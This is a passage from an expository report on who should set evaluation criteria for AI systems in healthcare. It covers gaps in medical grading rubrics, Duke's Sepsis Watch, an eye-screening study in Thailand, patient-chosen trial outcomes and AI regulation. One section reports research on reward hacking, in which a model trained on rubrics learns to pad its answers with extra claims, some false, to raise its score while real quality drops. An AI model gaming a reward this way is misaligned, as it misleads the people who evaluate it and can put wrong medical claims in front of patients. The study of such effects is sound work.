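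The two answers tied in 57.7% of the pairs, the original scored higher in 31.1%, and the answer with the error scored higher in 11.2%. If each tie counts as half a success, the original's success rate was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. On HealthBench Professional, 89.2% of the pairs tied and the success rate was 0.516.

The results varied widely by type of error. The table's last column gives the share of altered answers for which the rubric had no specific criterion about the changed content.

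| Planted error | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sending a patient for care she needs (under-triage) | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 45% |
| Sending a patient for urgent care she doesn't need (over-triage) | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% | 47% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 72% |
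| Wrong cut-off, such as a blood pressure target | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 88% |
| Invented study or statistic | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 95% |

A doctor who reads a question about chest pain knows, before seeing any answer, that a good answer must tell the patient to go to hospital. She writes a criterion for that, and an answer that says "wait and see" loses the points. But she can't foresee every drug an answer might mention, let alone every wrong dose. If her criterion is "recommends paracetamol", an answer that recommends a hundred times the safe dose still meets it. In the nine pairs with a dosage error, the reviewers said in every review that the error could change the patient's care.

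Writing longer rubrics doesn't solve this. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics with more criteria produced fewer ties, but the additional criteria favoured the wrong answer often enough that overall discrimination did not improve. The marking model is also part of the problem, since even when a criterion concerned the altered dose, it favoured the original with a probability of only 0.616.

Criteria can work well when a doctor foresees a particular mistake. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench rubrics to mark AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Where the rubric named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it. A low score on a doctor's rubric is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than a high score is of safety.

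### Two partial remedies

Farrow and colleagues first tried adding a criterion for each type of error, such as recommending the right drug at the wrong dose. The marking model then identified 61.8% of the wrong treatments but only 30.8% of the wrong doses. It seemed to do best on invented evidence, identifying 90.6% of it.

That last result was largely misleading, but a doctor who saw only the 90.6% would have thought her new criterion was excellent. The researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024. The marking model still labelled the evidence as fabricated in 29 of them, in some cases because it treated 2026 as a future date. It also rejected real studies from before 2024 in 8 answers out of 10.

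The second remedy was to check facts on the web. A model broke each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each and judged whether the results supported it. The researchers tried this on 380 pairs whose scores had tied. The system picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and judged it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it found about 78% of the errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these flags may have been right.

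A hospital could use the checker to decide which claims a pharmacist should look at, especially those about doses, which doctors' rubrics rarely cover. The checker raises too many flags for the hospital to use it to pass or fail a chatbot.

### When criteria become training rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model writes answers, a marking model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A gap in the rubric then affects what the model learns to write as well as how people judge it.

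In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and science questions. Three advanced models then compared its medical answers with those it gave before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

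On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The answers had become much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

This is probably because 90.2% of the points in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. If a model adds ten claims to an answer, of which seven match criteria and three are false, it gains points for the seven and loses none for the false ones unless someone thought to penalize those errors.

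Doctors wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which put more weight on avoiding errors (22.5%) than these model-generated rubrics do. Mahmoud and colleagues still saw the same pattern on HealthBench questions. The model's HealthBench score kept rising during training, even as judges without a rubric came to prefer the untrained version. This result is tentative because the judges were themselves models and the researchers ran the training only once in each set-up.

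A poor marking model gives more undeserved credit. With one such model, the three judges unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in the medical training and 65% later, compared with 15% to 21% throughout with a better model. A common mistake was to give full credit when a criterion broke the one-condition rule by containing several conditions and the answer met only one of them.

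Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing a rubric's defects before training starts. Professionals can help with the second approach by adding penalties for false statements and padding. They should also read some of the trained model's answers without looking at the rubric, because that was how the decline in quality showed up here.

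### Expert labels without expert practice

Professionals also label the examples used to judge systems that classify images or predict outcomes. Developers call these labels "ground truth" and measure a system's accuracy against them, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* explains. The labels are less certain than the name suggests. If two doctors disagree about a case and a third breaks the tie, the label records only the majority answer.

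Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a large American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools for radiology. Each tool had performed well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried it in practice. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish experts' "know-what", the conclusions that labels record, from their "know-how", how they deal with uncertainty while working. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow on a scan can look at an older scan, read the patient's history or ask a colleague. The label "no tumour" doesn't record these checks, so a tool can match it on the test images without being able to do the checking that made the radiologist's conclusion reliable.

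Better labels would help, but a hospital can't write all of a radiologist's know-how into them. The hospital also needs to run the tool on its own recent cases and have its radiologists explain why they disagree with any of the results. Some disagreements will come from information the tool never had, and changing the threshold can't fix those.

### Professional self-interest

Doctors have something to lose from software that does part of their work, so a sceptic might expect them to write criteria that only a doctor could meet, or that require a chatbot to send every patient to a doctor.

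The scores on HealthBench are evidence against the first suspicion, that the physicians who wrote the rubrics were trying to protect their profession. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its latest models outperformed physicians on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. On HealthBench Professional, doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports.

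This doesn't prove they were disinterested, because they weren't in charge. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own product on it, so the company had an interest in the opposite result. Rubrics that reward completeness may also favour a model, which can produce a long answer in seconds, over a doctor who thinks three sentences are enough. The 15-point gap could therefore partly reflect a preference for long answers.

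The second suspicion, self-interest, is harder to dismiss. In Farrow and colleagues' study, the rubrics penalized 73% of the answers that wrongly kept a patient away from care, but only 47% of those that wrongly sent one to it. Doctors may be blamed for a missed emergency, and in many health systems they earn money from extra visits, while the patient spends an unnecessary night in an emergency department. But a missed heart attack is far worse than a wasted night, so a doctor with no personal stake would also worry more about missing an emergency. The scores alone can't show whether the rubrics reflect self-interest or sensible caution.

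Leaving professionals out would be a poor response to either suspicion. The lay people who wrote nutrition criteria never mentioned whether a diet was safe, and a rubric with that gap could do more harm than one that sends too many people to a doctor. Other people can also question a criterion once it is written down. If a doctor wants every answer about headaches to recommend an appointment, someone can ask her how many people would have to come in for each illness found. Patients can then help decide whether finding the illness justifies that many appointments.

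## Bringing clinicians and patients into the design

In co-design, clinicians or patients join a project while its purpose, target and threshold are still undecided, whereas a doctor who writes a marking rubric usually judges a system that others have already designed. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used co-design to develop a sepsis alert called Sepsis Watch, and the team published an unusually full account of who made which decisions.

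### Sepsis Watch

Frontline clinicians at Duke proposed the project in October 2015, after an earlier warning system had worn staff out with alarms without improving patients' outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) lists data scientists, statisticians, information technology leaders, rapid response nurses, and doctors from the emergency department, wards and intensive care on the team, but no patients.

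The clinicians first agreed on a definition of sepsis that a computer could apply. They based it on SEP-1, Medicare's quality measure, and chose the time windows and cut-offs themselves. By this definition, 68% of sepsis cases at the hospital occurred within 24 hours of the patient's arrival in the emergency department, so the team decided to start there. Clinical leaders had also noticed that patients often received some of the recommended treatment but missed the follow-up steps due after three and six hours. A more accurate alert wouldn't solve that problem, because somebody has to track the steps that follow it.

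The team therefore gave the job to the rapid response nurses. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitors all the emergency patients on a tablet, reads the records of those at high risk and phones the emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that a patient probably has sepsis, the nurse checks that the patient gets the treatment. The earlier alert had relied on busy ward staff, but this one goes to a nurse who has agreed to look at it.

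| Decision | What Duke chose | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find sepsis early and complete the recommended treatment | Health system leaders |
| Definition of sepsis | Criteria close to SEP-1, with local time windows | Clinicians from several fields |
| Balance of errors | Favour a high share of correct alerts | Clinical leaders |
| Who receives alerts | Rapid response nurses | Clinicians on the team |
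| Changes after launch | Approve or reject each proposal | A committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders |

The team set the threshold partly by how many high-risk alerts one nurse could handle, which they agreed was at most four an hour. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases three days after the event to see whether the threshold made sense. On an average day, about seven patients were at high risk and another 14 already met the definition of sepsis. Engineers still made technical choices, such as leaving one component out of the first version of the model because it took a lot of work and added little accuracy.

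Designers met repeatedly with nurses while developing the application, and the nurses changed both the software and the routine around it. An early version let users "snooze" a patient, which removed the patient from the screen for 12 hours. A later version kept every patient visible, which was probably wise because there is evidence that muting repeat alerts can hide important ones.

After the launch in November 2018, the rapid response nurse at first phoned a charge nurse, who managed arrivals and was supposed to pass the message on. The team found that the message had to go straight to the bedside nurse. The next version of the software showed whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics as well as whether the patient had received them, so the caller could tell whether to speak to the doctor or the nurse.

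These are small changes, and a data scientist working from patient records would have had trouble thinking of any of them.

### What the nurses and doctors thought

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after the launch. The nurses thought the tool was accurate and much better than the score they had used before. The doctors trusted it less and described cases it had missed and false alarms it had raised. One said every phone call was "completely disruptive to workflow".

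Three of the nurses had helped develop Sepsis Watch, compared with one of the doctors, which may be why the nurses trusted it more. But the nurses also used the software every day and received reports on its success, while the doctors mainly experienced it as an interruption. Those differences alone could explain the gap in trust.

One doctor complained about the model itself. Whenever the doctor ordered blood cultures, "sixty minutes later I'll get a phone call from Sepsis Watch". By then the doctor had already considered infection and decided against the full sepsis treatment. The model's inputs, like those of Epic's first sepsis model, include signs of a clinician's suspicion, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate. Duke's developers deliberately included these signs because they made predictions more accurate. The team included emergency doctors, but the model evidently still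 sometimes alerted doctors to what they already suspected.

The nurses solved a different problem, how to open a call with the emergency doctors, without help from the designers. They had hardly dealt with these doctors before Sepsis Watch, and some doctors asked who they were and worried that a record of the call could lead to a lawsuit. So the nurses gave their name, mentioned something from the patient's record to show they had read it, and asked whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis.

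Duke's team described Sepsis Watch to staff as a tool and never used the words "artificial intelligence". This may have avoided some resistance, but it fits poorly with shared design. Both groups told the interviewers they didn't understand the model well enough to judge whether it was valid.

### Whether co-design made the difference

Duke planned to compare patients' care before and after the launch. The main measure was how many patients received the recommended treatment steps on time, with deaths, intensive care and length of stay as secondary measures. From March to August 2018, 1,377 patients developed sepsis in the emergency department. Of these, 51% had antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. Sendak and colleagues reported these baseline figures but no results for the period after the launch.

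A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. When the project began, Medicare was moving towards publishing hospitals' SEP-1 results, which gave Duke another reason to improve them. The team considered randomly assigning patients but worried that staff trained on Sepsis Watch would also treat the comparison patients differently. They hoped a later trial would randomly assign whole hospitals.

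Even that trial wouldn't isolate the effect of co-design, because it would compare ordinary care with a package of a model, a tablet, trained nurses and many phone calls. Measuring what co-design adds would require two teams to build alerts from the same data, one with nurses and doctors and one without. Researchers would then have to randomly assign each hospital one of the alerts. Duke's staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch, not counting students and trainees. That is roughly four people working full time for a year, and the trial would also need a second team.

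Duke's account is still good evidence for the narrower claim that clinicians on the team changed particular decisions for reasons anyone can check. Those decisions may not suit other hospitals. By Duke's definition, 6.5% of adults who came to the emergency department had sepsis, while the three definitions Dutta's team tried at Mass General Brigham each counted at most 2.9% of encounters. The patients also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the definition.

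In June 2019 Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of two community hospitals. Some of the doctors interviewed had suggested it would be more useful in such hospitals than among specialists who think about sepsis all day. Most of the staff there presumably had no part in the original design, so they would not have gained any benefit that depends on taking part.

### An accurate eye test in Thai clinics

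At about the same time, a Google project in Thailand ran into trouble with a model that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In laboratory tests, the model's sensitivity and specificity had both been above 90%. Thai nurses already took these photographs and sent them to specialists, but patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result, which the model could give within minutes.

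In a study published in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google examined 11 clinics that used the model. It rejected photographs that weren't clear enough, including about a fifth of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Many clinics had no room they could make dark enough for clear photographs. Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. For some patients this meant a long journey and a day without pay, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

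Rejecting poor photographs is a sensible safety feature. But the accuracy figures covered only the photographs the model would grade, and the laboratory tests didn't show how many it would reject in a clinic with the lights on. The developers could have learned about the lighting from nurses and about the cost of a referral from patients.

The model itself performed well in a 2022 study by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues of more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai clinics. It detected about 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with about 85% for the specialists who read the same photographs, and its specificity was almost identical to theirs. The problems in 2020 had come mostly from the conditions in the clinics and the rules for referral, which clinic staff know about.

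Good test results can also hide faults in the model. In *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma, a Google model for medical text and images. On a benchmark of 200 chest X-rays, it had answered 84% of questions correctly, compared with 77% for the best of three radiology residents. But given an X-ray of a baby with a large build-up of fluid around the heart, MedGemma reported a normal heart size. It also failed to suggest tuberculosis in a child who had it, in a region where finding tuberculosis is one of the main reasons to take a chest X-ray.

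These are individual cases chosen to illustrate failures, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The explanation is still plausible, because children make up about 3% or less of the images in the large public collections that developers commonly use. A pediatric radiologist would probably have asked about the share of children in the data before looking at the benchmark.

Working with local clinicians doesn't guarantee an accurate tool either. South African clinicians and Dutch engineers developed CAD4Kids, a tool for detecting pneumonia in children's X-rays. At a large hospital, it had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%, and its performance varied between groups of children, such as those who had and hadn't been exposed to HIV.

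### Who can say what is good enough

Many medical AI projects still involve clinicians mainly to label data. *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease* (Yu, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of software that outlines parts of the heart on scans of people born with heart defects. Clinicians evaluated the results in just two of the studies, and in many of the others they only labelled the images.

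Researchers usually score software that outlines the heart by how much its outline overlaps with an expert's. The score is twice the volume the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so a perfect match scores 1. One study reached 0.967 for the whole heart, but scores for the veins that carry blood from the lungs to the heart fell as low as 0.631. A surgeon planning to reconnect a baby's veins would care much more about the vein score. Whether an outline that scores 0.631 is usable depends on where the errors are and what the surgeon plans to do, and an engineer can't work that out from the score.

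Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI experts and eight clinicians in the Netherlands in 2024 for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The AI experts said they couldn't decide what makes a model good enough, what its limits are or which safeguards it needs without clinical insight. One said that a developer without a clinical background would find it very difficult to judge which problems are critical.

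The clinicians weren't sure either, and wanted to be told when a result was reliable enough to base a treatment on. One could work out what a performance measure meant but couldn't "immediately say whether it's good or not". Experts and clinicians also disagreed about safeguards. Some experts wanted the software to refuse patients outside the group it was trained on. One clinician objected that a doctor should make that judgement, because some people of 72 are fitter than their age suggests and some in their sixties are frailer.

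All the clinicians worked in specialist centres, and only 8 of the 26 invited took part. Those who did were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues, which makes their uncertainty about the numbers more striking.

Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026), in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, asked intensive care staff how confident an AI system should be before it raises an alert. The planned system would predict complications such as strokes and kidney injury. They spent three days in November 2023 in a unit for patients recovering from heart and chest surgery, and interviewed 14 nurses, doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Staff agreed that the system should be very confident, but their thresholds ranged from 75% to 100%.

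Even the lowest of these figures is extremely demanding. Under the net benefit formula, someone who acts only when the risk is at least 75% is treating a false alarm as three times as harmful as a correct alert is useful. At 90%, the ratio is nine to one. One doctor asked for "99.999999%", which implies a ratio of about 100 million to one. Everyone who gave a figure would have rejected even Oregon's sepsis alert, which had a positive predictive value of 26%.

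I doubt that these staff really think an unnecessary check does more harm than an early warning of a stroke does good.

The clinicians already work among constant alarms, about 85% of them false by one nurse's estimate, and the researchers had no prototype to show them. The researchers might have gotten more useful answers by asking how many patients the clinicians would check to find one real complication, or by asking again after the clinicians had tried the system for a month. One doctor said the team would trust a new tool for a while and then decide from experience whether it was accurate.

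The same staff were much better at explaining why a tool would fail. They rarely used their hospital's existing sepsis prediction tool. Heart patients can go into a kind of shock that looks like sepsis, and staff thought this caused the algorithm to make mistakes. Another problem was old data. Nurses on a busy shift fall behind in recording results, so a supposedly real-time system may be using measurements from hours earlier. London's ambulance dispatch computer also relied on out-of-date information.

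A design team can use this kind of knowledge immediately. Setting the threshold takes more work, because staff may know a great deal about alarms without having a considered view on a percentage.

### How patients added fatigue to arthritis trials

The clearest case of patients noticing something professionals had left out comes from rheumatoid arthritis research and predates modern medical AI. In the early 1990s, an international group, OMERACT, helped specialists agree on what every arthritis drug trial should measure. The list included swollen and tender joints, pain, disability, a blood test for inflammation, and overall ratings by the doctor and the patient. It took some account of patients' experience, but patients hadn't helped write it.

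In 2002 OMERACT invited 11 people with rheumatoid arthritis to its conference. They told the researchers that fatigue, which wasn't on the list, was one of the most important effects of the disease. Sarah Hewlett and colleagues later interviewed 15 patients, who described an exhaustion unlike ordinary tiredness. Most didn't discuss it with their doctors, and those who did felt dismissed. A doctor could therefore see arthritis patients for years without learning how much fatigue mattered to them.

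Researchers then checked whether questionnaires could measure fatigue reliably and whether fatigue scores added anything to the existing measures. In 2006 OMERACT recommended measuring fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis trials wherever possible. Patients had identified the missing outcome and researchers had found a way to measure it, and either group would have found it hard to do both.

Researchers now use a fairly standard method to agree on a "core outcome set", the minimum that all trials of a condition should measure. They collect possible outcomes from earlier trials and from interviews with patients. Patients and professionals then rate each one in a Delphi survey, a series of anonymous questionnaires. After each round, participants see how others rated the outcomes and can change their own ratings. A meeting settles the outcomes that remain in dispute.

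A common rule includes an outcome if at least 70% of participants rate it as critical and fewer than 15% rate it as unimportant. The result can depend on the mix of participants. Suppose 80 professionals and 20 patients take part, and all the patients but only 60% of the professionals rate fatigue as critical. The total is 68%, so fatigue is excluded. With 50 people in each group and the same rates, the total would be 80%, which meets the 70% threshold. Counting the groups separately avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide what happens when they disagree.

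Anonymous voting has an advantage over a committee because patients don't have to contradict a professor publicly. But a survey that starts from a list written by professionals may leave out an outcome that patients would have added. The 11 patients in 2002 could bring up something nobody had asked them to rate.

### Patients in AI projects

*The ethical application of artificial intelligence in digital health* (Armstrong and Winter, 2026) makes a similar case for AI, using the example of pulmonary hypertension, or high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Doctors can measure the disease in many ways, including how far a patient can walk. The emPHasis-10 questionnaire started from interviews with patients and covers topics such as energy, confidence, independence and the effects on family and friends. A model trained only on what hospitals routinely record can't learn to predict a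 loss of independence if nobody recorded it.

Questionnaires are also imperfect, because a patient who expects a new drug to work may report feeling better even if it doesn't. Armstrong and Winter want developers to use questionnaires alongside clinical measures. They also point out that carers often manage devices, respond to alerts and notice when a patient is getting worse, but design teams don't consistently include them.

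Their main practical advice is to involve patients before a specification defines success. Stanford's hospital involves them later. By May 2026, it had a year and a half of experience asking patients about new AI tools before introducing them, according to STAT News' *How Stanford patients help expose 'fault lines' in health AI adoption* (2026). In an article quoted in Stanford FSI's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, the organisers wrote after the first year that patients gave "valuable, actionable insights" without delaying the reviews. This suggests that consulting patients need not slow reviews, though the organisers were judging their own programme.

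A panel that sees a tool just before the hospital introduces it can still ask for a clearer explanation or advise against using it. But changing the target variable then would mean retraining and retesting the model. A patient's objection to using cost as a proxy for need, for example, would have been far easier to act on before the engineers trained the model.

Hospitals also tend to choose patients they already know. STAT News describes one Stanford panel member, Eric Gries, as "handpicked". He had cared for his wife through a heart pump and a transplant, and later for his brother-in-law after his transplant. Few people know as much about living with complicated medical technology, and a panel should want someone like him. But he can't tell the hospital much about patients who avoid doctors or don't speak English. To hear from them, a hospital may have to pay for their time, provide interpreters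 and go to them.

Even a well-chosen group may have no visible effect on the finished system. Armstrong and Winter cite work by Donia and Shaw, who found that machine learning makes it hard to see how users' input affects the result, partly because models change over time. Suppose patients ask a team to take independence into account, and the engineers add a questionnaire score for independence to 200 other inputs. The model may give the score almost no weight, and retraining may remove even that, but the team could still honestly report that it had acted on the patients' advice.

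*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) sets out the position of Europe's transplant society, which supports involving patients and professionals in design. Transplant recipients and patient representatives sat on the working group alongside surgeons, data scientists and ethicists. The group revised its statements until members agreed, without a formal Delphi survey or a voting threshold. This may have produced better wording than a vote, but it left no tally showing where patients and professionals differed.

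For a predictive model, patients can also check their influence more directly by using the side-by-side lists that help a team choose a target variable. If the lists with and without a change patients requested are almost identical, patients can see that the request made little difference and ask for something else while there is still time to change the model.

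## Assigning each decision and revising it

A patient or nurse who wants an AI system changed has to find someone with the power to change it. The fictional nurse in Wells and Park's report spent a week looking and found nobody. A project team can prevent this by agreeing who will make each of the five decisions before it buys or builds anything. The table shows one way to divide them, and a real team should add the name of the person responsible for each.

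| Decision | Who proposes | Who must be consulted | Who decides | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system is for | Managers or professionals, who see where the service falls short | Staff and affected people, who know what a goal would leave out | The manager or official who answers for the service, because someone has to weigh one group's interests against another's | The governing board or a regulator, because managers seldom suspend their own projects |
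| Target variable, including the definition of any condition | Data scientists, who know what the records contain | Front-line staff and affected people, who know how entries get into the records or go missing | The professional who leads the service, who knows what the target should stand for | Data scientists, who may find that people with the same need get different scores |
| Balance between missed cases and false alarms | Engineers, who can work out what each threshold would produce | Staff who answer the alarms, who know what other work they would put off | A panel on which affected people have at least half the votes, because they bear the results of both errors | Staff on duty, who know when they can't answer the alarms safely |
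| Standard for good output | Professionals, who know which mistakes are dangerous | Affected people, who know whether they can follow the advice, and engineers, who know whether a marker can apply the criterion | Several professionals together, because each has blind spots | Any professional who uses the output, who may be the first to see a dangerous one |
| When to change the system or switch it off | Anyone who uses it or bears its results, because each sees different failures | Engineers, who know what else a change would affect | A named manager with a deadline, because a faulty system keeps running while people discuss it | The professional in charge at the time, because harm can happen before a committee meets |

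People in the last column can suspend the system until the decider responds, but they can't write the new criterion. Many people can safely have this power, because a mistaken pause is usually easy to reverse. Staff must still be able to work without the system during a pause. London's ambulance service removed its paper records on the day it switched to a new computer system, which made going back to paper much harder.

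### An AI tutor in a school

Suppose a secondary school wants an AI tutor to help pupils with maths homework. Teachers want fewer simple questions, and parents want better grades. After hearing from both, the head teacher decides that the purpose is for pupils to be able to solve similar problems without help a month later. She must defend this choice to parents and to the school's governors, who can suspend the project.

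The AI tutor decides when a pupil has mastered a topic and can move on, so it needs a target variable. The developer's data scientists propose using correct answers in the software, which they already record. Pupils point out that anyone can get a correct answer by asking for hints until only one step is left. The head of maths therefore chooses a different target, which is a correct answer to a new question a week later with the hints turned off. This takes some lesson time and produces less data, but it is closer to what the school wants.

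The tutor also warns a teacher when a pupil seems stuck. Suppose that 15 pupils in a year group of 150 are really stuck in a typical week, and that each check takes five minutes.

| Setting | Warnings | Stuck pupils found | Stuck pupils missed | Unnecessary checks | Teachers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 30 | 12 | 3 | 18 | 2.5 hours |
| Low sensitivity | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 hour |

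The high setting finds three more pupils but leads to 15 more unnecessary checks. Teachers tell the panel that the extra checks would take an hour and a half away from a lunchtime maths club. Pupils, parents and teachers can weigh the three pupils against the club, but an engineer looking at the software's records wouldn't know that the club exists.

Several maths teachers write the standard for a good hint, and pupils say whether they understand the hints. If the AI tutor starts teaching a wrong method, any teacher can switch it off for her class that day. The head teacher then has two weeks to decide whether to have the tutor repaired, limit its use or drop it.

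A school often buys a finished product whose developer has already chosen the target and the threshold. Before the school signs the contract, the head teacher can still use the table to ask who made each choice and whether the school can change it.

### Dividing decisions by expertise

The table mostly follows the principle behind Kahn and Kohli's airliner example, in which passengers judge comfort and engineers judge strength. Kahn and Kohli like the principle because it treats every kind of expert with dignity. It also helps a team notice who is missing. They point to a framework for evaluating generative AI's social impact that nearly 60 specialists from industry, universities, government and civil society wrote without including experts by experience.

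But the parts of an airliner interact. Passengers might like bigger windows, but these need stronger frames, which add weight and burn more fuel. Passengers can judge the view and engineers can calculate the frame, but neither can work out from that how much a better view should add to the fare. The tutor has the same problem. If the teachers' standard makes it wait after each hint, more pupils may get stuck and set off warnings. The panel's chosen setting will then take more of the teachers' time than the panel agreed to.

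Somebody also has to decide how to classify each question. The number of hints could be a question about teaching, which teachers know best, or about frustration, which pupils know best. Whoever classifies it has a large influence on the answer. Kahn and Kohli leave open who should choose the experts and how to settle disagreements between them. They suggest deferring to one kind of expert on some topics and combining the views of several on others, but don't offer a rule for telling these topics apart.

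The principle also leaves out people's stake in the result, so the table gives affected people votes on the balance of errors. Kahn and Kohli allow for this omission by describing their approach as a complement to methods that start from who is affected.

### Settling conflicts

Voting suits a single question that divides benefits and burdens, such as the choice between the tutor's two settings. It can go wrong when people vote separately on questions that are connected. Suppose three governors vote on three statements about the tutor:

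| Statement | Governor A | Governor B | Governor C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils can use the tutor in the evening | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |
| A teacher answers every warning within an hour | Yes | No | Yes | Passes |
| No teacher works in the evening | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |

Each governor has a workable plan, but together they have promised both that teachers will answer evening warnings within an hour and that no teacher will work in the evening. They should vote on complete plans rather than on each part separately.

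A veto protects a group that would always lose a vote, but it favours whatever is already in place. Teachers could use one to block the tutor's launch, even for pupils who would have benefited, and the developer could use one to block changes to a bad tutor. A temporary power to stop the system gives much of the same protection without letting one group block a decision indefinitely.

The school could also score each plan for learning, cost and teachers' time, weight the scores and add them up. This makes people say how much they care about each criterion, but they may then argue just as much about the weights. A cheap tutor that teaches badly could also score highest, unless the school first sets a minimum for learning.

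A single accountable person can consider how the decisions fit together and can act quickly. But she may ignore everyone else, as London's ambulance managers ignored warnings about the radio network. She should therefore have to answer each serious objection in writing. Her answers will also help later. If the head teacher writes that the high setting is practical because a check takes five minutes, and checks turn out to take 15, everyone can see that her reason no longer holds.

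This is probably the best arrangement for most conflicts, as long as the panel's vote on errors binds her and staff can stop the system. If the teachers' standard and the panel's vote turn out to be incompatible, she should give the panel new figures and let it vote again.

### What rules and agreements offer

Existing rules grant much less. The table compares an Australian government standard, the EU's AI Act, a framework from the American Medical Association (AMA) and a union agreement at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system.

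| Rule or agreement | Who gets a role | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Australian standard on success criteria | Stakeholders | Information |
| AI Act, duties of organizations that use AI | Workers, and people about whom AI helps to make decisions | Information |
| AI Act, fundamental rights assessment | Groups likely to be affected | Consultation, if the organization chooses |
| AMA framework | Doctors, developers and health systems | Responsibility for harm, which is not in itself a say in the criteria |
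| Kaiser agreement, joint task force | Union representatives | Consultation |
| Kaiser agreement, AI that monitors staff | Unions | Information |

None of these gives professionals or affected people a final decision on the criteria.

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 12*, on defining success criteria, requires government agencies to choose several complementary metrics, consider which errors would do more harm, and document the trade-offs so that stakeholders understand them. Agencies should also re-evaluate the metrics over the system's life. This is sensible advice, but it leaves each agency to choose who makes these decisions.

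The AI Act's rules cover "high-risk" systems, which would probably include a tutor that assesses pupils to steer their learning. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The employer chooses who oversees the system, but must give them enough training and authority. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use may create a risk as the Act defines it.

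Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the possible effects on people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to identify who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and how complaints will work. The Commission's *Recital 96*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that they "could involve" representatives of those groups and independent experts. A school could therefore assess the risks to its pupils without consulting them. The Spanish consumer federation CECU warns in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) that this could encourage a "tick box culture".

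Workers may have stronger rights under other laws, because the European Commission's *Recital 92* leaves existing duties to inform and consult them in place. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved their start date for areas such as education and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028.

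*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA, in its October 2026 framework, divides responsibility for patient harm among physicians, developers and health systems and criticizes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such a clause can make a hospital cover the developer's legal losses, which gives the developer less reason to set the alert's threshold carefully if that decision is also the developer's.

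The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when so much of its development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The association has an obvious interest in limiting doctors' liability, but the argument would apply equally to teachers. The AMA also asked, in a 2025 position on federal AI policy, for physicians to be "full partners at every stage", including design and governance, though neither document obliges developers to agree.

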